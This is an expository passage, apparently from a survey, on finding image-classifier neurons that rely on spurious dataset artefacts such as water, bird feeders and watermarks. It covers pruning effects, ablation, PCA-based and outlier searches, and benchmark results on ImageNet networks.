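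The objection also doesn't apply to accuracy before retraining, because a network with random weights has no learned accuracy to preserve. VGG-16's 91.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after losing 45% of its neurons is still the best evidence for pruning neurons with similar preferred images, though the gradient ranking may explain part of that result.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

A pruned network can match the original's accuracy and still make different mistakes. Li and colleagues note that the two networks may differ greatly in how well they recognise particular classes. Their analysis therefore separates the images that only the original classified correctly from those that only the pruned network did. If accuracy on 10,000 images falls by 0.1 points, the pruned network may have misclassified ten images that the original got right and corrected none of the original's errors, or misclassified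 310 and corrected 300.

Average accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. In Qin and colleagues' table, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 73.14% to 73.21% after pruning, a gain of seven correct classifications in a test set of 10,000 images. Each class has 100 test images, so the network could have classified 30 fewer images correctly in one class and 37 more across the others. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with random subsets of neurons, the losses did fall mainly on a few classes.

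Pruning neurons by their average score is especially likely to remove those that respond to rare content. Suppose a neuron matters for only one class in a hundred, with a gradient of 100 on that class and zero on the rest. Its average is 1, so the ranking would remove it before a neuron with a gradient of 2 on every image, although deleting it could ruin accuracy on that class. The same applies to neurons for unusual examples within a class, such as a breed of dog that appears in only a few training photographs.

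Grouping neurons by their images should offer some protection here, and Hubens and colleagues give this as one of their aims. A neuron with a unique image forms its own group, so it is kept however low its rank. But a rare neuron can still be lost if its image resembles those of common neurons. The Komondor feature that Dreyer and colleagues found could easily be grouped with features for mops or other long-haired dogs, and pruning would keep only one member of that group.

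Both image-based studies report overall accuracy, so readers can't tell from them whether rare classes fared better or worse. Anyone who prunes a network this way can check by counting, for each class, the images that the network misclassifies only after pruning. Li and colleagues' tool displays these images beside pictures of what each filter responds to in them, and lets the user take a filter off the deletion list before the next round of pruning.

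## When does a neuron that fires only in one context show reliance on a dataset artefact?

A neuron that fires only in one context shows reliance on a dataset artefact if the classifier uses its activation as evidence for a class and the context isn't part of that class's object. Top patches can't establish this because they show what excites the neuron, not how later layers use its output. The strongest evidence comes from images that contain the context without the object.

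### Core, spurious and harmful features

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. For the class "boat", a hull is core and water is spurious.

Singla and Feizi had trouble explaining spurious features to the people who labelled neurons for them. They first described a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Participants then counted a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. Singla and Feizi therefore asked instead whether the feature is part of the object.

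Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature spurious if it often occurs with a class but also occurs without it, and if the classifier uses it as a sign of the class. If the classifier doesn't use it this way, the feature is merely correlated with the class. A spurious feature is harmful when it is enough to make the classifier predict the class in an image with no object of that class.

The condition matters because a network needn't learn every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, treats the two questions separately. It counts a label y and an attribute a as a data artefact if

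P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

and then tests which of these artefacts the trained model relies on. If 5% of all photographs show boats, but 40% of photographs with water do, water and "boat" are such a pair. But so are hulls and "boat", so someone still has to judge what belongs to the object.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful spurious feature. In a spurious class extension, the classifier assigns a class to images that don't contain its object, for example by classifying an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird. Test accuracy won't reveal this if the test set has no empty feeders. A spurious shared feature appears with one class more often than with another, and the classifier wrongly assigns images of the second class to the first. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, and the classifier labels fountains as fireboats, which does lower test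 accuracy. A bird feeder can cause both kinds of error, since bees on a feeder may also be classified as hummingbirds.

### Four claims and their tests

Someone who sees nine patches of boats on water and concludes that the network relies on water is making four claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The neuron's top patches share a context | Look at more patches and at a second probe dataset |
| The context excites the neuron, and the object doesn't | Use heatmaps, cover parts of the image, or edit it |
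| The neuron's activation raises the class's score | Multiply weight by activation, or ablate the neuron |
| The context alone changes predictions | Run images with the context and no object |

A context shared by all of a neuron's top patches can be weak evidence that the neuron relies on it. Suppose that 95% of the boat photographs in a dataset show water. Nine chosen at random will all show water 63% of the time (0.95⁹), so a neuron that detects hulls could easily have nine top patches that show water. Cropping to the receptive field won't remove the water in later layers, where the field covers most of the image.

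Singla and Feizi's labellers saw only five images per neuron, all from one predicted class. To check whether five were enough, Singla and Feizi took the class's 65 most strongly activating training images for each neuron and asked people to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons labelled spurious, most participants said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. This is good evidence about the top 5% of images in one class, but the neuron may respond to something else in the remaining images or in other classes.

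A second probe dataset can reveal that a neuron responds to more than its top images in the first dataset suggest. When Neuhaus and colleagues ran their bird-feeder component (a weighted combination of neurons) on a second dataset, OpenImages, many of the top images showed red flowers. They attribute this to the flower-like parts of hummingbird feeders and the scarcity of feeders in OpenImages. "Bird feeder" was a reasonable name for what the component responded to in ImageNet, but it was too narrow.

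### Does the context excite the neuron?

Singla and Feizi made their heatmaps by enlarging the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and laying it over the photograph. When one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, they altered the image to increase the activation, and the wires became more prominent. But the labellers seem to have relied mostly on the heatmaps. In their written reasons, they mentioned "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and "amplified" ones 29 times.

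A heatmap shows where the activation is high, but pixels elsewhere in the receptive field may have contributed to it. Covering the object and the context in turn, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square, helps show which one the neuron responds to. If, in an image of a boat on water, the neuron still fires when the boat is covered but not when the water is, it is responding to the water.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) edits a real photograph instead of covering part of it. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to raise or lower one neuron's activation, with a penalty for changing the object. For a neuron that Singla and Feizi's participants had labelled spurious for "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab hardly changed.

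The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly as well. This shows that the edited background affects the classifier's confidence in that class, but not that this neuron is responsible, because adding sand also changes the activation of every other neuron that responds to sand.

### The same patches in two networks

Suppose that a network has a "water" neuron, which outputs 5 when a photograph shows open water and 0 otherwise, and a "hull" neuron, which outputs 3 when it shows a boat. The hull neuron's weight for the class "boat" is 1, and the strongest rival class always scores 2.5. The table gives the score for "boat" with two different weights for the water neuron:

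| Photograph | Water weight 0.8 | Water weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Boat on land | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Open water, no boat | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Both networks classify every boat correctly because boats always score above 2.5. Open water scores 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 in the first network, which classifies it as a boat, and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the second, which doesn't. If there are only two classes, softmax gives open water a boat probability of 82% in the first network and 12% in the second.

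The water neuron has the same top patches in both networks. Its activation depends on the layers below it, and its weight for "boat" is applied afterwards, so we could not distinguish the networks by looking at more patches.

Water alone triggers "boat" whenever the weight is above 0.5. At 0.4 it contributes 2.0, which isn't enough by itself but can still change the result in a difficult case. If a half-hidden hull produces an activation of 1, the "boat" score is 3.0 on water and 1.0 on land, so the network recognises the boat only on water. At this weight, the feature is spurious but not harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense.

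### Weights and ablation

For neurons in the penultimate layer, the contribution to a class is easy to calculate. The logit of class k for image x is

f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

where φ_j(x) is the activation of neuron j, w_kj its weight for the class, and b_k a constant. Ablating neuron j by setting it to zero lowers the logit by exactly w_kj φ_j(x). A neuron in an earlier layer has no direct weight for a class, so one has to ablate it and run the rest of the network again.

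For each class, Singla and Feizi showed people only the five neurons with the highest average contribution to that class. This excludes neurons that barely affect the class, but it can also exclude a neuron that strongly affects a small group of images. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. A neuron that adds 4 to the hummingbird logit on those images and nothing on the others would have an average contribution of only 0.6.

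The neuron's weights for rival classes matter too. If the water neuron has a weight of 0.8 for both "boat" and "lakeside", it raises both scores equally and doesn't favour "boat" over "lakeside". The neuron's contribution to the score gap between any two classes is its activation multiplied by the difference between its weights for those classes.

The result of an ablation test also depends on which images one uses and what one measures. In the boat example, ablating the water neuron lowers the score of a boat on water to 3.0 in both networks, so neither prediction changes. Counting changed predictions on ordinary boat photographs would therefore suggest that neither network relies on water. But the boat logit falls by 4.0 in the first network and by 0.5 in the second. Ablating the neuron on images of open water also reveals the difference, because the first network then stops predicting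 "boat".

Ablating one neuron can also miss reliance that several neurons share. Suppose three water neurons each add 1.4 to the score for "boat", so that an image of open water scores 4.2. With one neuron ablated, the image still scores 2.8, above the rival class's 2.5, and is still classified as "boat". Networks often contain look-alike neurons, so it makes sense to ablate all the neurons with similar contexts together.

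A large ablation effect can also be ambiguous if the neuron is polysemantic. Oikarinen and Weng's neuron 136 responds to both dogs and snow, so if ablating it lowered accuracy on huskies, the network could have been relying on the neuron's response to the dog rather than the snow. One can test this by ablating the neuron on images that show only one of the two.

### Images with the context and no object

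Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the context alone triggers a class by collecting real photographs of that context. They sorted the nine million images in OpenImages by how much a suspect component contributed to the class, and two people checked that each chosen image showed the spurious feature without the object. They kept 75 images for each of 100 features.

At least two of four classifiers also had to assign each image to the class. The collection therefore shows that such errors happen in real photographs, but not how often. Measuring the error rate for open water would require a sample of open-water photographs chosen without using a classifier.

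Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take images that the model doesn't assign to a given class, add the suspected signal, and measure the share that switch to that class. This "spurious score" is easy to calculate for a hospital tag, which you can paste onto any X-ray, but it is much harder to add water to a photograph of a car without changing anything else.

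The opposite approach is to damage the context in images that do contain the object. Singla and Feizi add noise to the region that a neuron's heatmap highlights,

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where z is random noise, σ sets its strength, and m is the heatmap, with values from 0 to 1. They chose noise because blacked-out regions would be unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

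A background usually covers a larger area than an object part, so it receives more noise. For the class "house finch", noise with σ = 0.25 lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 25 percentage points when added to the spurious region and by 3 when added to a core region. When Singla and Feizi increased σ for the core region until the total noise was about the same, accuracy fell by 60 points. The order also reversed for two other birds, the coucal and the jacamar. For "drake", noise on the spurious region still lowered accuracy more, by 46 points compared with 17. Singla and Feizi report similar trends after this correction, but the reversals show that comparing regions at a fixed σ can be misleading.

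Neuhaus and colleagues object to such alterations more generally. Accurate masks take a lot of work, a blacked-out object still has a recognisable outline, and a box large enough to hide the outline may cover much of the picture. Vision transformers allow another approach because they divide an image into pieces called tokens. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removes tokens one at a time and checks whether the important ones lie outside the object. Reliance on spurious features varied considerably with the training method even when the architecture was the same, so a result for one network can't be assumed to hold for another.

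Removing the context from an image and showing the context alone can lead to different conclusions about whether a network relies on it. In the boat example, removing the water changes neither network's predictions, but one network classifies open water as a boat.

### Legitimate context

People use context too. Someone who sees a blurred white shape on a lake will reasonably guess that it is a boat, and a network with a water weight of 0.4 uses the water in much the same way to recognise a half-hidden hull.

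Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other, and that such correlations can still be reliable. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness.

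A review of machine-learning papers found that very few used a causal definition of spurious correlation. In most, the definition depended on whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held for new data, would be used by a person, or caused harm. One network discussed in the review detected pneumonia using the position of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays, a correlation that is spurious by all four standards. The standards give different results for a classifier that uses water to recognise boats. A person would use water as a clue, but it fails in a boatyard, and whether the errors do any harm depends on what the classifier is for.

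An engineer therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake before testing for it. Classifying an empty lake as a boat is wrong for any purpose. Scoring a boat higher on water than on land may be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs but not in one that counts boats in dry storage. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that telling relevant features from spurious ones takes common-sense knowledge, so it is natural to leave the final decision to people.

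### An object and context that never occur apart

If every boat in the probe dataset is on water and every photograph of water contains a boat, the dataset can't show which of the two excites the neuron, or whether water alone makes the network predict "boat". Adding more maximally activating patches doesn't help, because every extra patch contains both.

When a dataset has too few images that separate an object from its context, one can look for more elsewhere. Neuhaus and colleagues searched Flickr for terms such as "hummingbird feeder" because OpenImages did not have enough suitable images. If no collection has such images, one can generate them. Augustin and colleagues altered images of other classes to maximise a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted a shark although the picture still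 showed a fireboat or an alligator and had no visible shark features.

Generated images have a similar weakness, because image generators also learn from photographs. If a generator's training images rarely showed a hull without water, it may add puddles or reflections when asked for a boat in a desert. Someone should look at the generated images before drawing conclusions from the classifier's response.

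### A neuron that several classes use

A neuron has a separate weight for each class, so it can be harmful for one class and harmless for another. Singla and Feizi's participants labelled neuron 925, which probably responds to water, spurious for several animals. Noise on the regions it highlighted had very different effects on a standard ResNet-50:

| Class | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
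|---|---|
| American coot | 3.1 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 3.1 |
| Black swan | 4.6 |
| Hippopotamus | 27.7 |
| Drake | 41.5 |

Each percentage comes from 65 images, so a difference of 3.1 points is only two images. The differences between the top three rows are too small to interpret, but the gap between those rows and the last two is large.

The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another, and Neuhaus and colleagues report that some neurons received both labels. A neuron that detects water, for example, would be core for the lake class, because water is part of a lake, but spurious for the boat class. Calling a neuron spurious without naming the class is therefore misleading. Ablating a neuron affects every class that uses it, so ablation results should list each class separately.

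### Signals that nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to notice a context first. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can expose a spurious signal to people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. They then compared networks that had a spurious score above 0.85 to normal networks that scored below 0.1.

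The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, which score pixels by their importance; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-supplied concept; and rankings of the most influential training images. Attribution maps highlighted a tag when the image contained one, but they often gave false alarms by doing the same for normal networks. The maps didn't reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

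Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. When participants didn't know about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a defective network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. When participants did know, only those given TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

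This is a serious warning, although the study didn't include top patches. A search for top patches covers the whole probe dataset, so if a neuron responds to tags, the search can bring up tagged X-rays even when nobody is looking for tags. The viewer still has to notice the tag and realise that it has no medical meaning.

Blur and brightness artefacts are harder to detect because they have no location for a crop or heatmap to pick out. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss such signals. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), an analysis of neurons found a black border left by a microscope but missed an artificial brightness change in chest X-rays. Grouping the X-rays by how the network processed them clearly revealed the change.

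Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures are hard to interpret. In one test, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals and pure noise scored 0.965. They instead trained 100 networks with an artefact and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which group its network belonged to. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the artefact and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

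The explanations therefore contain information about the artefact, but Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't see it. Their classifier was also trained on networks with the same artefact it later had to detect. An engineer who has only one network and doesn't know what the artefact is has no such examples.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes the human viewer from the search. It looks for concepts that a vision transformer relies on for a class but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased environment. The method needs no human labels, but it needs images in which the artefact and the class appear separately. It can't flag a signal that is missing from its list of concepts.

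Signals such as brightness, blur and colour are simpler to test without the explanation. One can change each signal in images from every class and calculate the spurious score. This takes a few passes through the test set and doesn't require a neuron whose patches make the signal visible.

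## What have searches for artefact-detecting neurons found?

Searches of ImageNet classifiers have found hundreds of neurons, or combinations of neurons, that add to a class's score but respond to something other than its object, such as a bird feeder, graffiti or a watermark. The largest search labelled 630 such features in 357 of the 1,000 classes, and a stricter one labelled 322 in 233 classes. For a hundred features from the stricter search, there are real photographs without the object in which the feature still triggers the class. The totals depend heavily on which neurons people looked at and what they counted as spurious, so they are poor estimates of how many artefacts a network relies on.

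### Drawing up a shortlist

The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, each with 1,000 weights, one per class. That makes about two million neuron-class pairs, too many for people to check, so a search has to begin with a shortlist.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) made the list shorter by fitting a new final layer with a penalty on its weights. In the simplest form of this idea, training minimises

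loss + λ · Σ|w|

and a larger λ pushes more of the weights to exactly zero. If a class is left with ten non-zero weights, a person can look at the top patches of all ten neurons. The new layer may weigh the neurons differently from the old one, though, so the original network may not rely on a spurious feature that turns up this way.

Singla and Feizi criticise a later step, in which people had to name what several images had in common without a heatmap to guide them.

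Barlow, another method from 2021, looked for neurons whose activations were associated with the network's mistakes. It can't find a background that leads to correct answers, because if a network recognises every drake from the surrounding water, there are no mistakes to analyse. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked neurons by their average contribution to the class's logit, whether or not the predictions were right.

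### Five neurons per class

They applied this ranking to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. They picked 232 classes based on where several networks were most and least accurate. For each class's top five neurons, five paid workers judged whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", the majority called all five features spurious.

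Spurious features appeared at every rank from first to fifth, but more often among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons. Searching beyond the fifth rank would therefore probably have found more, as Singla and Feizi acknowledge.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to the other 768 classes:

| | Classes searched | Neurons judged | Called spurious | Classes with a spurious feature |
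|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 232 | 1,160 | 160 | 93 |
| Added in 2022 | 768 | 3,840 | 468 | – |
| Reported total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 630 | 357 |

Neuhaus and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with the 630 features in 357 classes, but that count belongs to the 2022 extension. (The two parts add up to 628, so either two labels changed or one of the figures is slightly off.)

A second study checked whether each neuron's heatmaps highlighted the same thing across the class's 260 most strongly activating training images, about a fifth of the class. They did for 96.5% of core features but only 547 of the 630 spurious features (86.8%), so 547 is the safer count of spurious features. Five workers judged each of the 5,000 neurons in each study, for a total of 50,000 judgements.

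### Combinations of neurons

A class's leading neurons often have nearly the same top images, as with the grooms and badgers, so five neurons may amount to only two or three different features. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked at combinations of neurons. They start from each neuron's contribution to the class's logit:

ψ_j(x) = w_j φ_j(x)

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these contributions over the class's training images, and call the method neural PCA. It finds the combination of neurons that varies most from image to image, then the one that varies most at right angles to the first, and so on. If v_l is the l-th combination and ψ̄ the class average, component l contributes

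α_l(x) = (Σ_j v_lj) · Σ_j v_lj (ψ_j(x) − ψ̄_j)

to the logit. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up to exactly the original logit.

Suppose two look-alike neurons always make equal contributions. The first component is then (1, 1)/√2. On an image where each neuron contributes 3 more than its average, α₁ = √2 × 6/√2 = 6, which is the pair's full contribution above average. The second component is (1, −1)/√2, and it contributes nothing because its entries sum to zero. The same patches would therefore appear once in a list of components, rather than twice as in a list of neurons.

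PCA also favours features that appear in only some of the images. The feeder neuron in the earlier example adds only 0.6 to the hummingbird logit on average, while a beak neuron adds about 3 on every image. But the feeder neuron's contribution jumps between 0 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the beak neuron's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, PCA gives the feeder neuron more weight.

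However, PCA can miss a context that is always present. If a water neuron added exactly 3 to the boat logit of every boat image, its contribution would have no variance, and PCA would remove it when subtracting the mean. Singla and Feizi's ranking would put that neuron near the top.

### Thirteen hours of labelling

Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and synthesised an image for each component by activation maximisation, starting from plain grey. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.

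A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's synthesised image, its five top training images and their heatmaps. To count as spurious, a component had to meet three conditions:

- The synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class's object.
- All five training images showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps mostly avoided the object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed 15, leaving 322.

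The researcher reviewed ten components per class, spending an average of four and a half seconds on each. The second person saw only the components the researcher had marked, so nobody checked the rest for features the researcher had missed.

Workers in Singla and colleagues' study labelled 12.6% of the neurons spurious, while Neuhaus and colleagues kept 3.2% of the components. Much of the difference arises because Singla and colleagues looked for any spurious feature, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful ones. The synthesised image is a good first test of harmfulness because its synthesis starts from a grey image. If the result shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone was probably enough for that classification.

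Each search found spurious features in classes where the other found none. The 2022 list covers 357 classes and the PCA list covers 233, so at least 124 classes have a spurious feature only in the 2022 list. Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 classes from the PCA list for a test set, and the 2022 search had found nothing spurious in 46 of them. These 46 include koalas (which the network associates with eucalyptus leaves), freight cars (graffiti), indigo buntings (twigs) and mountain bikes (forest).

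### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

A shortlist of neurons can miss an artefact that the network clearly uses, as with feeders in the hummingbird class. The second PCA component corresponds to the 15% of training images in which a feeder is clearly visible, and the third to another 15% that show part of one. The synthesised image for the second component contains a feeder but no bird.

Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the analysis on Singla and Feizi's network. Its five leading neurons for "hummingbird" had similar top images, and the workers hadn't found the feeder. The PCA components separated the feeder from the bird, so the network had learned the feature, but no single leading neuron showed it distinctly enough for people to notice.

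They then looked for feeders without hummingbirds in OpenImages. From the images that their network classified as hummingbirds, they took the 625 with the highest contribution from the feeder component. Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird, yet three standard classifiers (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also labelled them as hummingbirds. The same procedure gave 179 images for "freight car". A feature that adversarial training had made easy to see was therefore also present in networks trained without it.

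The classifiers predicted "hummingbird" even when a bee sat on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Feeders appeared only in training images of hummingbirds, so labelling a feeder "hummingbird" was never wrong during training.

### Scores for other networks

Neuhaus and colleagues call their collection of photographs without the object Spurious ImageNet. To score a network on one of its 100 features, they compare the photographs with ordinary test images of the class. The score, called the AUC, is the chance that a random hummingbird photograph gets a higher probability for "hummingbird" than a random photograph of a feeder. A network that ignored feeders should score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two groups apart would score 0.5. The table gives averages over all 100 classes:

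| Network | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | None | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L, from CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |
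| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | JFT-300M | 86.1% | 0.924 |

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, helped. The larger dataset has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is less likely to mistake a feeder for a hummingbird. Fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 classes removed some of the benefit, and ConvNeXt-L's score fell from 0.943 to 0.910. "Flagpole" and "bookshop" remained a problem even with the extra data.

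A network can have a high AUC and still misclassify the photographs. If it gave every feeder a hummingbird probability of 0.90 and every real hummingbird 0.99, its AUC would be a perfect 1, although it would classify every feeder as a hummingbird. The comparison is also unfair to the four classifiers, including ConvNeXt-B, that Neuhaus and colleagues used to choose the photographs. These four, and perhaps closely related models, probably score lower than they would on photographs chosen another way.

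Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks in a different way and got a different ranking. They measured accuracy with noise everywhere except the core region (C) and with noise on the core region only (S), then calculated

(C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

where a is the average of C and S. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Accuracies of 70% and 50% give a score of 0.25, while 90% and 70% give 0.5, because a network that is so accurate under noise has less room for a gap.

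Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so transformers seemed to rely more on context. In Spurious ImageNet, however, ViT-B matched the standard ResNet-50 and beat ConvNeXt-L. The tests measure different things, since noise around the object removes every kind of context, while Spurious ImageNet tests one context per class. The core regions also came from the neurons of a single ResNet-50, so a transformer that recognised a dog by a part outside those regions would score lower. It would be unwise to conclude from either test that transformers in general are more or less prone to spurious features than convolutional networks.

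Both average noise scores are well above zero, so on the whole these networks depend more on the object than on its surroundings. This corrects a 2021 claim by Singla and Feizi, who found that four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, and concluded that the networks didn't distinguish between them. They had measured the two losses on different sets of images, while the newer scores use the same images for both, with revised masks.

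Both tests suggest that adversarial training increases reliance on context. It lowered the average noise score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also has by far the lowest AUC in the table, though Neuhaus and colleagues had used that network to choose the photographs. Since both searches examined adversarially trained networks, some of the features they found may matter less in the networks people actually use.

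### Watermark detectors as outliers

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked for outlier neurons in a layer rather than starting from a class. They assumed that a watermark detector behaves differently from neurons that respond to fur, wheels or petals.

They synthesise several images for each neuron, usually five, and record how strongly every neuron in the layer responds to them on average. This gives neuron i a vector r_i with one entry per neuron in the layer. The distance between two neurons is

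d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2)

which is 0 when the two sets of images excite the layer in the same proportions. A standard algorithm then flags neurons that are more isolated than their nearest neighbours are, and a person looks at the synthesised images of the flagged neurons.

The method needs no photographs, which helps when the training data is secret or too large to search. One neuron in a CLIP network responds to *Star Wars*. Its top ImageNet patches are misleading because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images, but the synthesised image shows the theme clearly.

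| Network | Neurons in layer | Flagged | Apparent text detectors reported among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet-121, top 1% | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121, top 3.5% | 1,024 | 35 | 2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

Most of the flagged neurons were not text detectors. In the CLIP network, the most isolated neuron responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to respond to rare but legitimate things.

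Bykov and colleagues tested the ResNet-18 neuron that seemed to respond to Chinese characters by adding random characters to copies of ordinary photographs. The neuron separated the marked copies from the unmarked images with an AUC of 0.94. Several of its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters, although the algorithm hadn't flagged those neurons.

This shows what activates the neuron, but not whether any class depends on it. Some evidence suggests that several classes do. The network classified the synthesised images for this group of neurons mostly as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom", and other researchers had already linked cartons to Chinese watermarks in ImageNet. The outputs for "broom" and "safe" were also unexpectedly close, and the photographs that activated both had watermarks in common.

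In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained one network on 200 classes of photographs and ten of handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the digit classes from the distances alone. The combination of distance and algorithm used in the searches scored an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.53 when the same algorithm used ordinary correlations. This was an easy case, because white digits on black differ from ordinary photographs far more than a photograph with a small watermark does.

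The method depends on few neurons responding to the same artefact. If dozens of neurons responded to watermarks, they would be close to one another, so none would look isolated. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the unflagged neighbours in ResNet-18 are a mild example of it.

### Searching neurons by text

Dreyer and colleagues made it possible to search for neurons by typing a word. They already had an average CLIP-type vector ϑ for each neuron's top patches, and the same model can turn text into a vector. The search ranks neurons by

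cos(t, ϑ) − cos(t₀, ϑ)

where t is the vector for the typed text and t₀ is the vector for an empty text, which removes whatever similarity any text would have.

A search of a ResNet-50 for "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other text laid over images. A search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin. Such neurons may be a reasonable way to represent different people, but the network also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums.

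This search is limited because someone has to think of the word. Dreyer and colleagues partly get around this by also listing the neurons that matter for a class but match none of the expected words better than an empty text does. For the class "ox", people looked through these unexplained neurons and found some that respond to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three occur with oxen in ImageNet, for example in photographs of farmers ploughing. This step needed people to look at the patches, although the paper describes the method as operating without human input.

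The watermark neuron was also important for "safe", "bulletproof vest" and "Lakeland terrier". Bykov and colleagues had linked "safe" to watermarks using a different network and method, so the watermarks are probably in the training images.

### The "ox" audit

Dreyer and colleagues then audited the "ox" class. They wrote one list of valid concepts, such as curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, and another of spurious ones. They compared each neuron in the penultimate layer with both lists and measured its relevance to the class output. Neurons for horns and short, rough fur were relevant, but so were neurons for palm trees, Indian people and carts.

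To find out whether these features could trigger the class, they generated photographs of them with Stable Diffusion and compared the "ox" logits with those for real oxen. The AUC for separating the two sets was above 0.98 when the generated images showed only one of the three features. It fell to 0.91 when they showed all three, as an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's top five classes for more than half of these images. They didn't report a similar test for the watermark.

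These numbers are fairly reassuring. An AUC of 0.98 means that an image with one spurious feature outscored a real ox in at most 2% of comparisons, and images combining the features did so in only 9%. Having "ox" among the top five predictions is also a much weaker effect than a wrong classification. The features clearly raise the score for "ox", and several together raise it more, but the effect is weaker than that of the feeder, which four classifiers label as a hummingbird. In Neuhaus and colleagues' terms, palm trees look spurious for "ox" but probably not harmful by themselves.

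An audit of 26 more classes found spurious or background features in every one, including snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an Afro-American person for "steel drum". A class fails the audit if any relevant neuron matches something outside a list of valid concepts. With about 2,000 neurons and a short list, it would be surprising if a class passed, so the result is less serious than it sounds. A neuron can also match the list poorly because it responds to several things or to something abstract, as Dreyer and colleagues found in VGG-16. The audit is more useful as a list of suspected features to test with images, as they did for "ox".

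### What the searches have in common

These methods would miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. A ranking by average contribution can miss a feeder that appears in 15% of the images, PCA can miss water that appears in all of them, an outlier search can miss a watermark that many neurons detect, and a text search can miss anything that nobody searches for.

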